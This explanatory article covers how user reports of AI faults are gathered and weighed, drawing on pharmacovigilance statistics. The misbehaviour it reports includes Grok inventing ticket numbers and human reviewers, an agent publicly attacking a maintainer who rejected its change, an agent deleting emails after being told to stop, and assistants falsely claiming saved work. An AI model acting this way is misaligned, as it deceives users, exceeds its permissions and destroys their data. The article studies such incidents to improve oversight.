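| Step | Rate | Still in the process | Reports reaching the right team if this step alone were perfect |
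|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | 30% | 3,000 people | 200 |
| Send a report | 5% | 150 reports | 1,200 |
| Delivery | 80% | 120 reports | 75 |
| Correct sorting | 50% | 60 reports | 120 |

Sixty reports reach the right team, representing 0.6% of the people affected. Only 1.5% of affected people report at all, so even all the company's reports together would show a small fraction of the harm.

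Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. The reporting rate could rise by far the most, but sorting is probably the easiest to improve. The company already has the 60 reports it misfiled, so it can correct the software without persuading users to do anything, then rerun it on last month's tickets. Getting more people to report would also bring in more complaints about icons, which the same inaccurate software would have to sort.

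If the fault is that the assistant deletes files, I expect that, after the sorting of reports, users' ability to notice the fault would be the next thing the company could improve a lot with little work. The assistant could list what it deleted at the end of each clean-up.

A company with different rates would reach a different answer, so each company has to measure its own rates. Delivery and sorting are easy to measure because staff can submit test reports through the public forms and count how many reach the right team. Noticing and reporting are harder to measure because the company has no record of users who miss a problem or don't report it.

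The company is most likely to miss faults that affect few people. If the invented fault affected only 100 people, and each had an independent 0.6% chance of getting a report to the right team, there would be a 55% chance that the team heard nothing. Perfect sorting would cut that to 30%. The team is less likely to miss the folder-deleting update, because the people it affects tend to notice. The last section estimated four reports in the first week. At the same delivery and sorting rates, each has a 40% chance of reaching the right team, so there is a 13% chance that none does.

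### Reproducing the fault

An engineer who receives one of those reports will usually try to reproduce the fault. In the first year after Google extended its bounties to generative AI, it received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to fix or limit something. Google says the rate is similar across its wider bounty programme. Most of these reporters were deliberately looking for flaws, so ordinary thumbs-down ratings would presumably lead to changes much less often.

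Even a clear report with a video was sometimes not enough for staff to reproduce a problem. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, closely related models can answer the same question differently, and a problem may disappear and come back as developers adjust a model. Google explains that when staff fail to reproduce a problem, they can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the fault happens only about once in a hundred attempts. In that last case, they would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

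OpenAI's safety bounty requires that attacks using hidden text to hijack a user's AI agent work at least 50% of the time. This saves reviewers many hours of retrying, but an attack that works one time in ten would still be a serious problem if a criminal could try it on a million people. The threshold makes sense for awarding bounties but would be a bad way to judge which attacks are worth worrying about.

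Good records can replace much of the effort of reproducing a fault. Sy told the audience about a screenshot from ChatGPT's voice mode in which an image had rendered strangely. It came with no steps to reproduce the fault and no indication of how many people had seen it. Codex searched OpenAI's feedback store for similar complaints and found conversations whose records pointed to the right technical logs. It then traced the fault into the code and wrote a report and a proposed fix. This is a single success that an OpenAI employee chose to present, and Arize's account gives no failure rate, but the example does explain why companies are so keen to attach the conversation to a report.

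### Leads and verdicts

ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" is a rare case in which the public can follow a complaint all the way to a decision. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. The increase did not look especially alarming, and the habit continued.

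With GPT-5.4, both users and staff noticed many more creatures in the answers. This time the analysis showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per answer elsewhere. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal it had used to train that personality. In most of the datasets it checked, the signal favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the signal and filtered creature words from its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it in Codex.

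Users originally complained about tone, which wasn't enough to determine the right fix. OpenAI treated the complaint as a lead to investigate. A company treats a report as a verdict when it acts on the report alone. Using ratings in preference training comes close to this, because the ratings change the model's behavior without anyone checking whether each user was right.

A company can investigate a report on thin evidence, because a false lead wastes only an engineer's afternoon. It should want much more evidence before making a lasting change, because a wrong conclusion would change the product for everybody. But if the folder-deleting update destroys 400 folders a week, users lose about 57 more for each day the engineer spends carefully reproducing the problem. Two reports whose transcripts show the same destructive command would be a good enough reason to switch off the clean-up feature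 while the engineer works. If the reports turn out to be a competitor's invention, the company can switch the feature back on, and the competitor will have gained only the day or two it was off.

It is easier to find out who reads reports than who can withdraw a product because of them. OpenAI uses automated systems and a trained team to review reports of problematic content. Its Model Quality team may review websites that users report and apply filters so that ChatGPT relies on them less. Its safety and security bounty teams triage submissions and can pass them to each other. Google has specially trained teams for Gemini feedback and a single panel that decides bounty rewards. OpenAI's account of the goblins does not identify who decided to retire the Nerdy personality.

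Anthropic describes more of the route for reports from its own staff, who can use an emergency alert system, an open forum for concerns, or an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its safety commitments. Its published Risk Reports set out whether it will continue developing and deploying its models. They go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect some of the board. A user's report of a deleted folder would almost certainly never reach either body. A product manager would decide what to do about it, probably within a day.

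Whoever decides on a fix also has to check that it worked. Arize recommends monitoring whether reports of the fault, as a share of use, fall among people using the corrected version, and whether reports in related categories rise. If complaints about lost folders stop because the assistant now refuses to tidy anything, users will soon report it as "unhelpful" instead.

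## Reports that go to governments and outside researchers

A company that receives a report about its own product is judging a problem it caused, and it can keep its conclusion private. If a support agent at the invented company closes the programmer's ticket as "user error", or the product manager decides that four lost folders don't justify withdrawing the update, nobody outside the company learns of the decision. A regulator or researcher who received the same four reports would have no sales to protect, and might also have three more about a rival's assistant, which neither company could see.

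Some complaints never reach the company. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a case, taken from a post on X, in which a user suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, through the company's chatbot, Grok. For months Grok invented review queues, ticket numbers, 48-to-72-hour deadlines and human reviewers, although it had no access to any such system. Someone who complains to a chatbot about the chatbot may likewise wrongly believe that they have filed a report.

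Governments and outside researchers are independent of the developer, but they have less information. They can't look up the technical records of a session, as OpenAI's engineers can when a Codex user sends feedback, and they rarely know how many people used a product in a given week. A regulator can sometimes demand this information, but a researcher usually can't.

### Duties to report and rights to complain

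Both EU and Californian law oblige some developers to report their worst incidents. Both also let members of the public write in, but promise them much less in return. These are the routes as of December 2026:

| Route | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider | The national market surveillance authority | Within 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider investigates and corrects the fault; the authority acts within 7 days |
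| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's developer | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | The developer documents the incident and possible remedies |
| EU, complaints | Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act | The national market surveillance authority | No deadline | The authority takes the complaint into account |
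| California, developers | The developer of a frontier model | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | The office must review the report |
| California, the public | Anyone | The Office of Emergency Services | No deadline | The office may review the report |

The EU's AI Act calls a system high-risk if it does certain sensitive jobs, such as screening job applicants, or is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. While investigating an incident, the provider must tell the authority before changing the system in ways that could obscure the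 cause. Shaffer Shane and colleagues object that the Act's reporting deadlines are too long for emergencies, when responders may need information within hours or minutes.

Few companies, if any, have to file these reports yet, because the reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems and has little practical effect until the duties for those systems apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

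The postponement does not cover general-purpose models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most powerful ones must already report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm.

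The code treats user feedback as useful but optional. It lists collecting feedback as one example of how a company can monitor a model after release, along with anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties, and a company can choose other methods. To find serious incidents, signatories are also supposed to consider checking the news, social media and incident databases, and telling users where they can report directly. A company could do all of this and still give users' reports very little weight.

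Anyone can complain about a breach of any part of the Act, including its outright bans. But the complaint has to allege a breach, and the programmer can show that a folder is missing, which is not obviously one. The authority has to take complaints into account when it decides what to examine, but the Act does not guarantee an investigation or set a deadline for a reply. An authority that receives thousands of AI-written complaints may also have little time for genuine ones.

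California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Unlike the EU, California has a dedicated form for reporting AI incidents to the government. Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers must also publish a way for people to contact them whenever they release a new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

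The form is only for "critical safety incidents", which very few users will ever see. The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, covers deaths or injuries that result from loss of control of a model, or from tampering with or stealing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that an AI system carries out without meaningful human supervision. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts too, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

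The folder-deleting update falls far short of this. If each folder were worth $5,000, 400 deletions a week would cost users $2 million, and the damage would take almost ten years to reach $1 billion. Even then, it would not be the kind of damage that counts. The definition of deception also covers only a model deceiving its developer, so a user whose assistant lies about having saved their work has not witnessed a critical safety incident, however clear the evidence. Anyone who files a report also has to explain why the incident qualifies, which is a question for a lawyer.

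Under the law, the office "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review reports from the public. From 2027 it must publish an anonymised yearly summary covering only the incidents it has reviewed, so a user's report that nobody reviews won't appear in the published figures. Journalists can't request the original either, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor would receive the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed.

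Developers have a strong reason to report, since breaches can cost them up to $1 million each, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Only the attorney general can bring a case, so a user can't use this law to force a company to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the reports' consequences are unclear. The state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, which need not require developers to send anything to California.

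The official count of incidents will probably be very small. It could rise a little if companies report borderline cases to avoid a fine, but it will miss almost everything that goes wrong for ordinary users. If the first summary, due on 1 January 2027, lists no incidents, it will mean that the office reviewed none that met the definition, though users could still have lost many folders.

### Databases built from the news

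Public databases have a much lower threshold. The AI Incident Database gives each event a number and links it to published reports. It accepts submissions from the public, but much of its material comes from journalism. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think journalism favours events that are novel, emotive or deadly. A technical fault that delays a programmer by an afternoon is unlikely to make the news.

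The number of entries also depends on what the database's editors have been reading. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases that foreign media had largely ignored. This produced a better record of Kosovo, but Atherton warns against reading the clusters as evidence that a country has unusually many AI incidents.

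The date of an entry also doesn't show when the incident happened. Some of the 148 incidents date from 2020 and 2021. The roundup stops at Incident 1618, so anyone relying on it for July 2026 would have missed that month's GPT-5.6 file deletions, which are Incident 1671. Atherton mentions that several notable cases involving AI agents from late July would have to wait for the next roundup.

The OECD's monitor is broader and more automated. A language model summarises the press stories and explains why each one counts as an incident, which makes the monitor quick to update but means it includes incidents under a loose definition. One entry classifies job losses at Barclays as an "AI Incident" because the bank's use of AI made some work more efficient and led it to cut 5% of its workforce (OECD text marked as AI-generated). Job losses do hurt people, but a reader looking for faulty AI systems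 would have to exclude such entries.

The headlines can also overstate the evidence. In July 2026 the OECD monitor listed a story headed "AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs at Software Company". According to the summary under the headline, the source was a viral Reddit post claiming that an unnamed mid-sized company had laid off over 90% of its developers. Anyone who counted only the headlines would record this claim as a fact.

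Sorting incidents by severity might help, but even people who study them closely disagree about how bad they are. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses language models to classify entries in the AI Incident Database. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' agreement was 0.56 on which risk category of the EU's AI Act each incident belonged to, but only 0.31 on how severe the harm was.

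Several language models did worse on the EU categories. Four of the eight agreed with the reviewers' joint verdict less often than expected by chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the level of agreement between the two humans on every measure. But the researchers had refined the instructions on the same ten incidents, so they plan to check the improvement on others.

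### Collecting users' own posts

The Loss of Control Observatory collects evidence that users post themselves. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The observatory looks for scheming, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from those of the system's developers or users. It also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be covert or involve misaligned goals, but not necessarily both. For example, an assistant that openly ignores an order can count.

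The researchers ran a wide search and then applied a series of filters. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, they collected 3,391,950 posts on X that mentioned an AI system, used words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, removed 94.6% of them and left 183,420. The researchers call these "transcripts" in the paper's abstract, but they had not yet checked whether the images showed any.

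Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, including its images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A claim with no evidence scores 2, and a partial screenshot of something that could easily be a mistake scores 3. To reach the pass mark of 5, a post needs a transcript or screenshot with clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and a mundane explanation has to be less plausible. The behaviour may still be minor or the evidence incomplete. A 7 needs strong, verifiable evidence that would worry a sceptical expert. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. Software merged posts describing the same event, and the researchers reviewed 14 viral cases individually to avoid counting them twice, leaving 698 incidents.

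Nearly three-quarters of the 698 incidents scored 5. Twenty-nine scored 7, one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

To test the scoring, two expert reviewers rated 52 posts, and nine language models rated the same posts three times each. The weighted kappa between the two reviewers was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus, the highest of the nine models, so the researchers used it alone. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the consensus was usually an average of the two reviewers' scores, which is steadier than either reviewer's. Using only Opus 4.6 also meant that a Claude model scored some complaints about Claude,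 though adding GPT-5.4 as a second rater did not improve the results.

The bigger problem is that the 52 posts included examples of every behaviour the researchers were looking for, whereas only about one in 200 of the posts that reached the scorer in the real data passed. If the model wrongly passed one in 400 of the posts it should have rejected, about 460 of the 895 cases, or half, would be false, and a test on 52 posts would be very unlikely to reveal it. The test also measures whether the model and the experts read a screenshot the same way, not whether the event happened as the screenshot suggests.

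Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed the initial filter rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints about AI would not explain the rise in incidents. But several more capable coding agents came out during those months, and far more people may have been running them. The researchers accept that wider use, a change in models' behaviour and a change in reporting habits could each have contributed. Separating these causes would require usage figures that only the companies have.

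### Checking whether a post is genuine

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways a report can mislead. First, the screenshot may be forged, so the scorer rejects promotions, scams, memes and jokes, where forgeries are more likely, and checks whether the evidence is plausible. Second, the screenshot may be real but the poster's account of it false or exaggerated, so the scorer marks down posts with unclear context and must check whether a sceptical AI safety researcher would find the case noteworthy before giving it 7 or more. Third, the AI may simply have made a mistake, and the scorer should treat doubtful cases as mistakes. Fourth, the transcript may come from an experiment. The scorer tries to exclude experiments, but the researchers admit that it does so imperfectly.

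All four checks are mostly instructions to one language model that sees only the post. It can reject a clumsy forgery, but a careful one looks the same as a genuine post. The paper prints the scoring rubric and prompt, so a forger could also write a post to fit them. Links to shared chats are better evidence than screenshots, because the AI company hosts the conversation and the user can't doctor it. But they don't help much with coding agents, which often work outside the chat window, where a screenshot may be the only evidence.

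The researchers looked further into some individual cases. For the matplotlib incident they had Shambaugh's account, and the agent's owner later published its instructions, which had not explicitly told it to behave that way. For more important cases, they suggest contacting the person who posted. They also compare their data with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators can't verify every report, but the reports are still useful in bulk. Relying on large numbers of reports is a reasonable defence against honest mistakes, which tend to be scattered, but it works less well against deliberate forgeries, which can all skew the data in the same direction.

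The third problem, mistaking a fault for a scheme, is probably the most common. In one incident the researchers describe, which resembles the invented company's fault, a user told Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear the cache, and it deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs. The researchers describe this as a misinterpreted instruction, and they concede that limited ability may explain the most serious harms they found better than scheming does. The distinction makes little difference to a user who has lost files, but it matters a lot to the overseer, because a company would fix a misread instruction quite differently from a model that was hiding what it did.

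### What the Observatory misses

A text-only complaint would almost never enter the Observatory's data, since the search requires an image or a link. Posters on X are disproportionately technology professionals, so coding agents appear often, while chatbots in schools or hospitals rarely do. Developers may be unable to share a transcript because it contains their employer's code. The researchers believe the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than their figures suggest, but they can't say by how much.

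As with sabotage, users can't report what they never notice. The Observatory can find a case where an assistant falsely claimed to have saved a file, because the user eventually looked for the file, but if an assistant hid something successfully, no one would post about it. A fall in the number of incidents could therefore mean that models had become more honest or better at hiding things.

Despite these gaps, the Observatory finds cases that the news-based databases record late or never. Its data include an agent built with the OpenClaw software that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. This appears to be the same event as the AI Incident Database's Incident 1542, in which an OpenClaw agent tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. A post about the event was in the Observatory's data by mid-March 2026.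 The database dates the incident to 23 February but did not number it until May at the earliest. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of their incidents, although many of them would hardly count as harm by its standards.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, gives another reason for this kind of work. Companies and governments may have too little incentive to monitor every developer's models and share what they find, whereas charities and independent researchers can search public posts without anyone's permission. The paper relies partly on the Observatory's results, so it does not independently confirm them, and it acknowledges that public sources alone have real limits.

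The Observatory has continued to collect posts. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Software developers had posted most of them. Most of the incidents caused no significant harm, but a growing share involved more serious deception or misalignment.

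July's total looks less dramatic beside the earlier figures. The Observatory had already counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, about ten a day, which is roughly July's rate. If its method stayed the same, incidents did not climb steadily but fell by about half between March and June and then recovered. The drop by June therefore seems to need as much explanation as the rise in July.

The OECD's monitor turned press coverage of the July figures into a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. Anyone counting entries would find one incident where the Observatory counted 300. The machine-written explanation below the headline also refers to "injury to persons via cyberattacks", which suggests much more serious harm than the Observatory's own statement that most of the incidents had done little harm.

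## Telling a new problem from ordinary complaints

The number of reports about a fault is the number of people it affects multiplied by the share of them who report it, and an overseer usually sees only the total. When the Loss of Control Observatory's monthly count rose 4.9-fold, more people could have been affected, or a larger share of them could have reported it. The invented company has the same difficulty interpreting the reports in its own inbox.

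Suppose a company's software labels 40 reports as "file problems" in an average week when nothing new is wrong. This is the background rate. The weekly count varies by chance, and if people report independently of one another, its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average, or about 6.3. A common rule sets the alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or about 59 reports here.

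If a fault affects 20,000 people in a week and 0.2% of them report it, the 40 extra reports bring the total to about 80, and the alarm almost certainly goes off. If only 0.05% report it, the 10 extra reports bring the total to about 50, and the alarm goes off only 12% of the time, even though the harm is the same.

It is harder to infer the cause or size of a problem from the number of reports. Forty extra reports could come from 20,000 people reporting at 0.2%, from 800 people reporting at 5%, or from a popular post that reminded people of the report form when nothing new had gone wrong. An alarm is good evidence that something changed, since chance alone would push the count to 59 about once in six or seven years, but it is poor evidence of what changed or how much. An overseer can learn even less from a quiet week, which rules out a large fault only if the overseer knows roughly how many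 people would have reported one.

The company would miss the folder-deleting update if it watched only the total, because four reports a week would raise it from 40 to 44. But if the company counts deleted folders separately, and normally hears of one a fortnight, four in a week would happen by chance only about once in eleven years. Narrow categories make small faults easier to detect, but they also produce more false alarms. With 200 categories, each with the same small chance of a false alarm, the company would get about one every three weeks.

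The normal number of reports also rises with use of the product. If use grows by half, a normal week brings 60 reports instead of 40, and the alarm goes off more often than not. A company can correct for this by counting reports per thousand sessions. Reports also tend to arrive in clumps, after an outage or a busy Reddit thread, which makes weekly counts vary more. If the true standard deviation were 12 instead of 6, an alarm set at 59 would go off falsely about three times a year.

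### What share of people report

Drug regulators have worked with this problem for decades because they rely on doctors and patients to volunteer reports of suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, so the share reported varied about ninefold, from 2% to 18%. At those rates, 40 extra reports could mean 220 affected people or 2,000.

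People do report serious problems more often. *Barriers to COVID-19 vaccine surveillance* (Noh, Ko and colleagues, 2023) describes a December 2021 survey of 2,993 South Korean adults under 50. About 12% of those who had side effects after a vaccine dose said they had reported them, compared with half of those whose side effects sent them to hospital or a doctor. The survey counted telling a health professional as reporting, which raised both figures. Reporting also varied by vaccine. After adjusting for age, sex and severity, the researchers found that people who received AstraZeneca's vaccine had 1.6 times the odds of reporting side effects as those who received Pfizer's. They suggest that people given a vaccine they did not want may have been more willing to complain. Chatbot users might behave the same way if they are moved without warning from a version they liked to a new one.

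A legal duty to report may change little. Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, read the records of 500 patients at a Quebec heart and lung hospital, from before and after Canada began requiring hospitals to report serious events in December 2019. They found 302 serious events and no evidence that anyone had reported any of them. The hospital's register held 76 reports from about 32,000 stays. If the sample was typical, those reports covered about 0.4% of serious events. The true gap is probably smaller, since Canada's definition includes any worsening in the health of a patient on medication unless someone shows that the drug did not cause it.

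### Comparing complaints with other complaints

An overseer who doesn't know how many people used a product can still ask whether one kind of complaint takes up an unusual share of the reports about it. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed this idea on Britain's Yellow Card reports. The ratio divides the share of a drug's reports that concern a given side effect by the same share for other drugs. The invented company could compare versions of its assistant instead:

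| | Deleted folders | Other file problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version, first week | A = 4 | B = 40 | 44 |
| Older versions, previous 50 weeks | C = 25 | D = 1,975 | 2,000 |

PRR = [A / (A + B)] ÷ [C / (C + D)] = 9.1% ÷ 1.25% = 7.3

Reports of deleted folders make up about seven times their usual share. Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what would be expected if the version made no difference, and here it is about 19. The four reports pass all three tests in the first week, while the simple alarm on file problems does not go off.

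Some differences in reporting don't change the ratio. If users of the new version complain twice as readily about everything, A and B both double and the ratio stays the same. If they complain twice as readily about deleted folders alone, perhaps because of a news story, the ratio nearly doubles without any extra harm. If the update also changes how the assistant names files and 400 people object, deleted folders make up only 4 of 444 reports and the ratio falls to 0.7. Drug-safety researchers describe a related problem called masking, in which many reports of the same side effect from other drugs can hide it in the drug under study.

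The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft from the EU's drug regulator, calls a high ratio only a "signal of disproportionate reporting". Staff have to check for duplicates and assess the cases medically before treating it as a potential safety problem. The absence of a signal doesn't show that the drug is safe. If no other product has ever drawn a report of the event, calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero, so the agency's software enters 99.9 instead. AI overseers would meet this case often, because new kinds of complaint may have no baseline.

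Most signals point to something already known. Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness, and the remaining 17%, about 80, needed further work. That is a reasonable yield for a search meant to find rare surprises, but someone also had to sort through the other 400.

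A ratio of 7.3 also does not mean that the new version is seven times as dangerous. According to *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer*, a study of US drug reports, such analyses cannot estimate absolute or relative risk. Individual reports may also be wrong about the cause. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, a review of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, describes a trial in which investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to treatment. Three of the five patients had been taking a placebo. AI companies have an advantage in finding the cause, because a session record may show the command that deleted the folder.

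### Bursts after publicity

In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) tracks the side-effect reports that followed. In the five months before any press coverage, the national centre received an average of 6 reports a month. The average rose to 25.5 after newspaper stories in early 2018, and to 79 during four months of television coverage later that year. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programmes mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Reports of dizziness, which the programmes did not mention, also rose, from 0.2 to 7 a month.

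The researchers attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect feel it, or blame the drug for an ordinary symptom. The increase could also have come from patients who already had problems and learned that there was somewhere to report them. If 120 patients a month had been having trouble all along, the reporting rate would have had to rise from 5% to 66%. That is a large rise, though late reports of old cases would account for part of it. Television coverage also came after the newspaper stories, so its larger effect may be partly due to them.

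MacKrill and colleagues cite an earlier episode in New Zealand, where reports rose by 1,866% after the first television story about a change to a common thyroid medicine, as another example of the effect of publicity. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes what appears to be the same change as a new formulation that led to hundreds of reports, and says this warning should have reached Israel. When the manufacturer changed the tablets sold there in 2011, doctors began to hear of hormonal problems but didn't connect them to the new formulation because they didn't know about it. Publicity may therefore produce complaints about a harmless change, but when a change isn't announced, people may not recognize it as the cause of real problems. Users of an AI model face the same difficulty if the company updates it without telling anyone.

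Reports about a new drug often climb for about two years and then decline, a pattern called the Weber effect, according to *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems*. The same review describes a "ripple effect", in which attention to one drug brings in more reports about similar ones. So after the GPT-5.6 deletions, an overseer should expect more reports of lost files from users of other coding assistants, even if those assistants had not become worse.

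An overseer can partly separate new problems from the effects of publicity by recording when each problem happened as well as when it was reported. If a news story on Tuesday brings 200 reports of lost folders, and 180 of the losses happened before Tuesday, the story mostly prompted people to report earlier losses. General publicity about an assistant should also increase reports about every version, so a rise confined to one version is harder to attribute to publicity.

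### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a standing system for making such comparisons. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences of it, and an administrator combines the reports as they arrive. A pattern in the reports, rather than any single report, leads to action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or campaign group.

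This kind of reporting is tied to one system, whereas public incident databases collect news about any AI product. In one invented example, a hospital gathers reports from staff and patients about software that writes up medical appointments. Each error alone might look like a typing slip, but if the reports show repeated errors in records of visits about pregnancy complications, the hospital tells the supplier and gives its maternity staff temporary rules for using the tool.

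The proposal's best real-world support is a contrast between two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passed each complaint to the bank concerned and required a reply, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or law that came from its complaints as a whole. Officials who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) have found side effects by searching its reports for patterns. This suggests that looking for patterns helps, but vaccines also have a regulator with an established routine for acting on what it finds, which may explain some of the difference.

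Dai and colleagues think social media sometimes combines individual reports by accident. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, about a week after releasing it, once complaints had filled Twitter. Reddit posts about people whose "spiritual delusions" ChatGPT seemed to encourage drew no comparable response. The researchers concede that the second problem was harder to fix, but they suspect the format also mattered, because a pattern is easier to see in a timeline full of similar screenshots than in long personal stories.

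They knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so they argue for it by analogy. They admit that people may manipulate it or never hear of it, that a developer may suppress what it learns, and that outside projects tend to run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that collected drivers' pay data, no longer exists.

### Deciding when one group reports too much

A companion paper supplies the statistics. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system. Their test flags a group when

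share of reports > β × share of users

where β is a number that the overseer chooses. The groups can be demographic, or they can be batches of a medicine, so they could equally be versions of a model. If a new version has 10% of the users and β is 2, the test looks for convincing evidence that it produces more than 20% of the reports.

An overseer who checks after every report and stops at the first striking result will eventually find one by luck. One of the paper's tests avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of £1. Each report from the new version multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each report from any other version multiplies it by 0.875. If the new version produces exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches £10 is at most 10%. If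 the new version produces 30%, the stake typically grows by nearly 3% per report and reaches £10 after about 80 reports. The actual method adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive, which takes somewhat longer.

Testing many groups requires stronger evidence for each. With ten versions under test, the stake has to reach £100 before the overseer flags one, which doubles the number of reports needed to about 160. The reports needed therefore grow much more slowly than the number of groups.

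The test shows that a group is over-represented among the reports. To conclude that the group suffers more harm, the overseer has to assume a limit on how much more readily its members report. If they send at most *b* times as many reports per case of harm as the average user, their risk is at least β/*b* times the average. Dai, Gradu and colleagues give the example of β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, which implies at least 40% more harm. But if early adopters of a new version report twice as readily as everyone else, a flag at β = 2 doesn't show that they suffer more harm. The overseer can't work out *b* from the reports alone.

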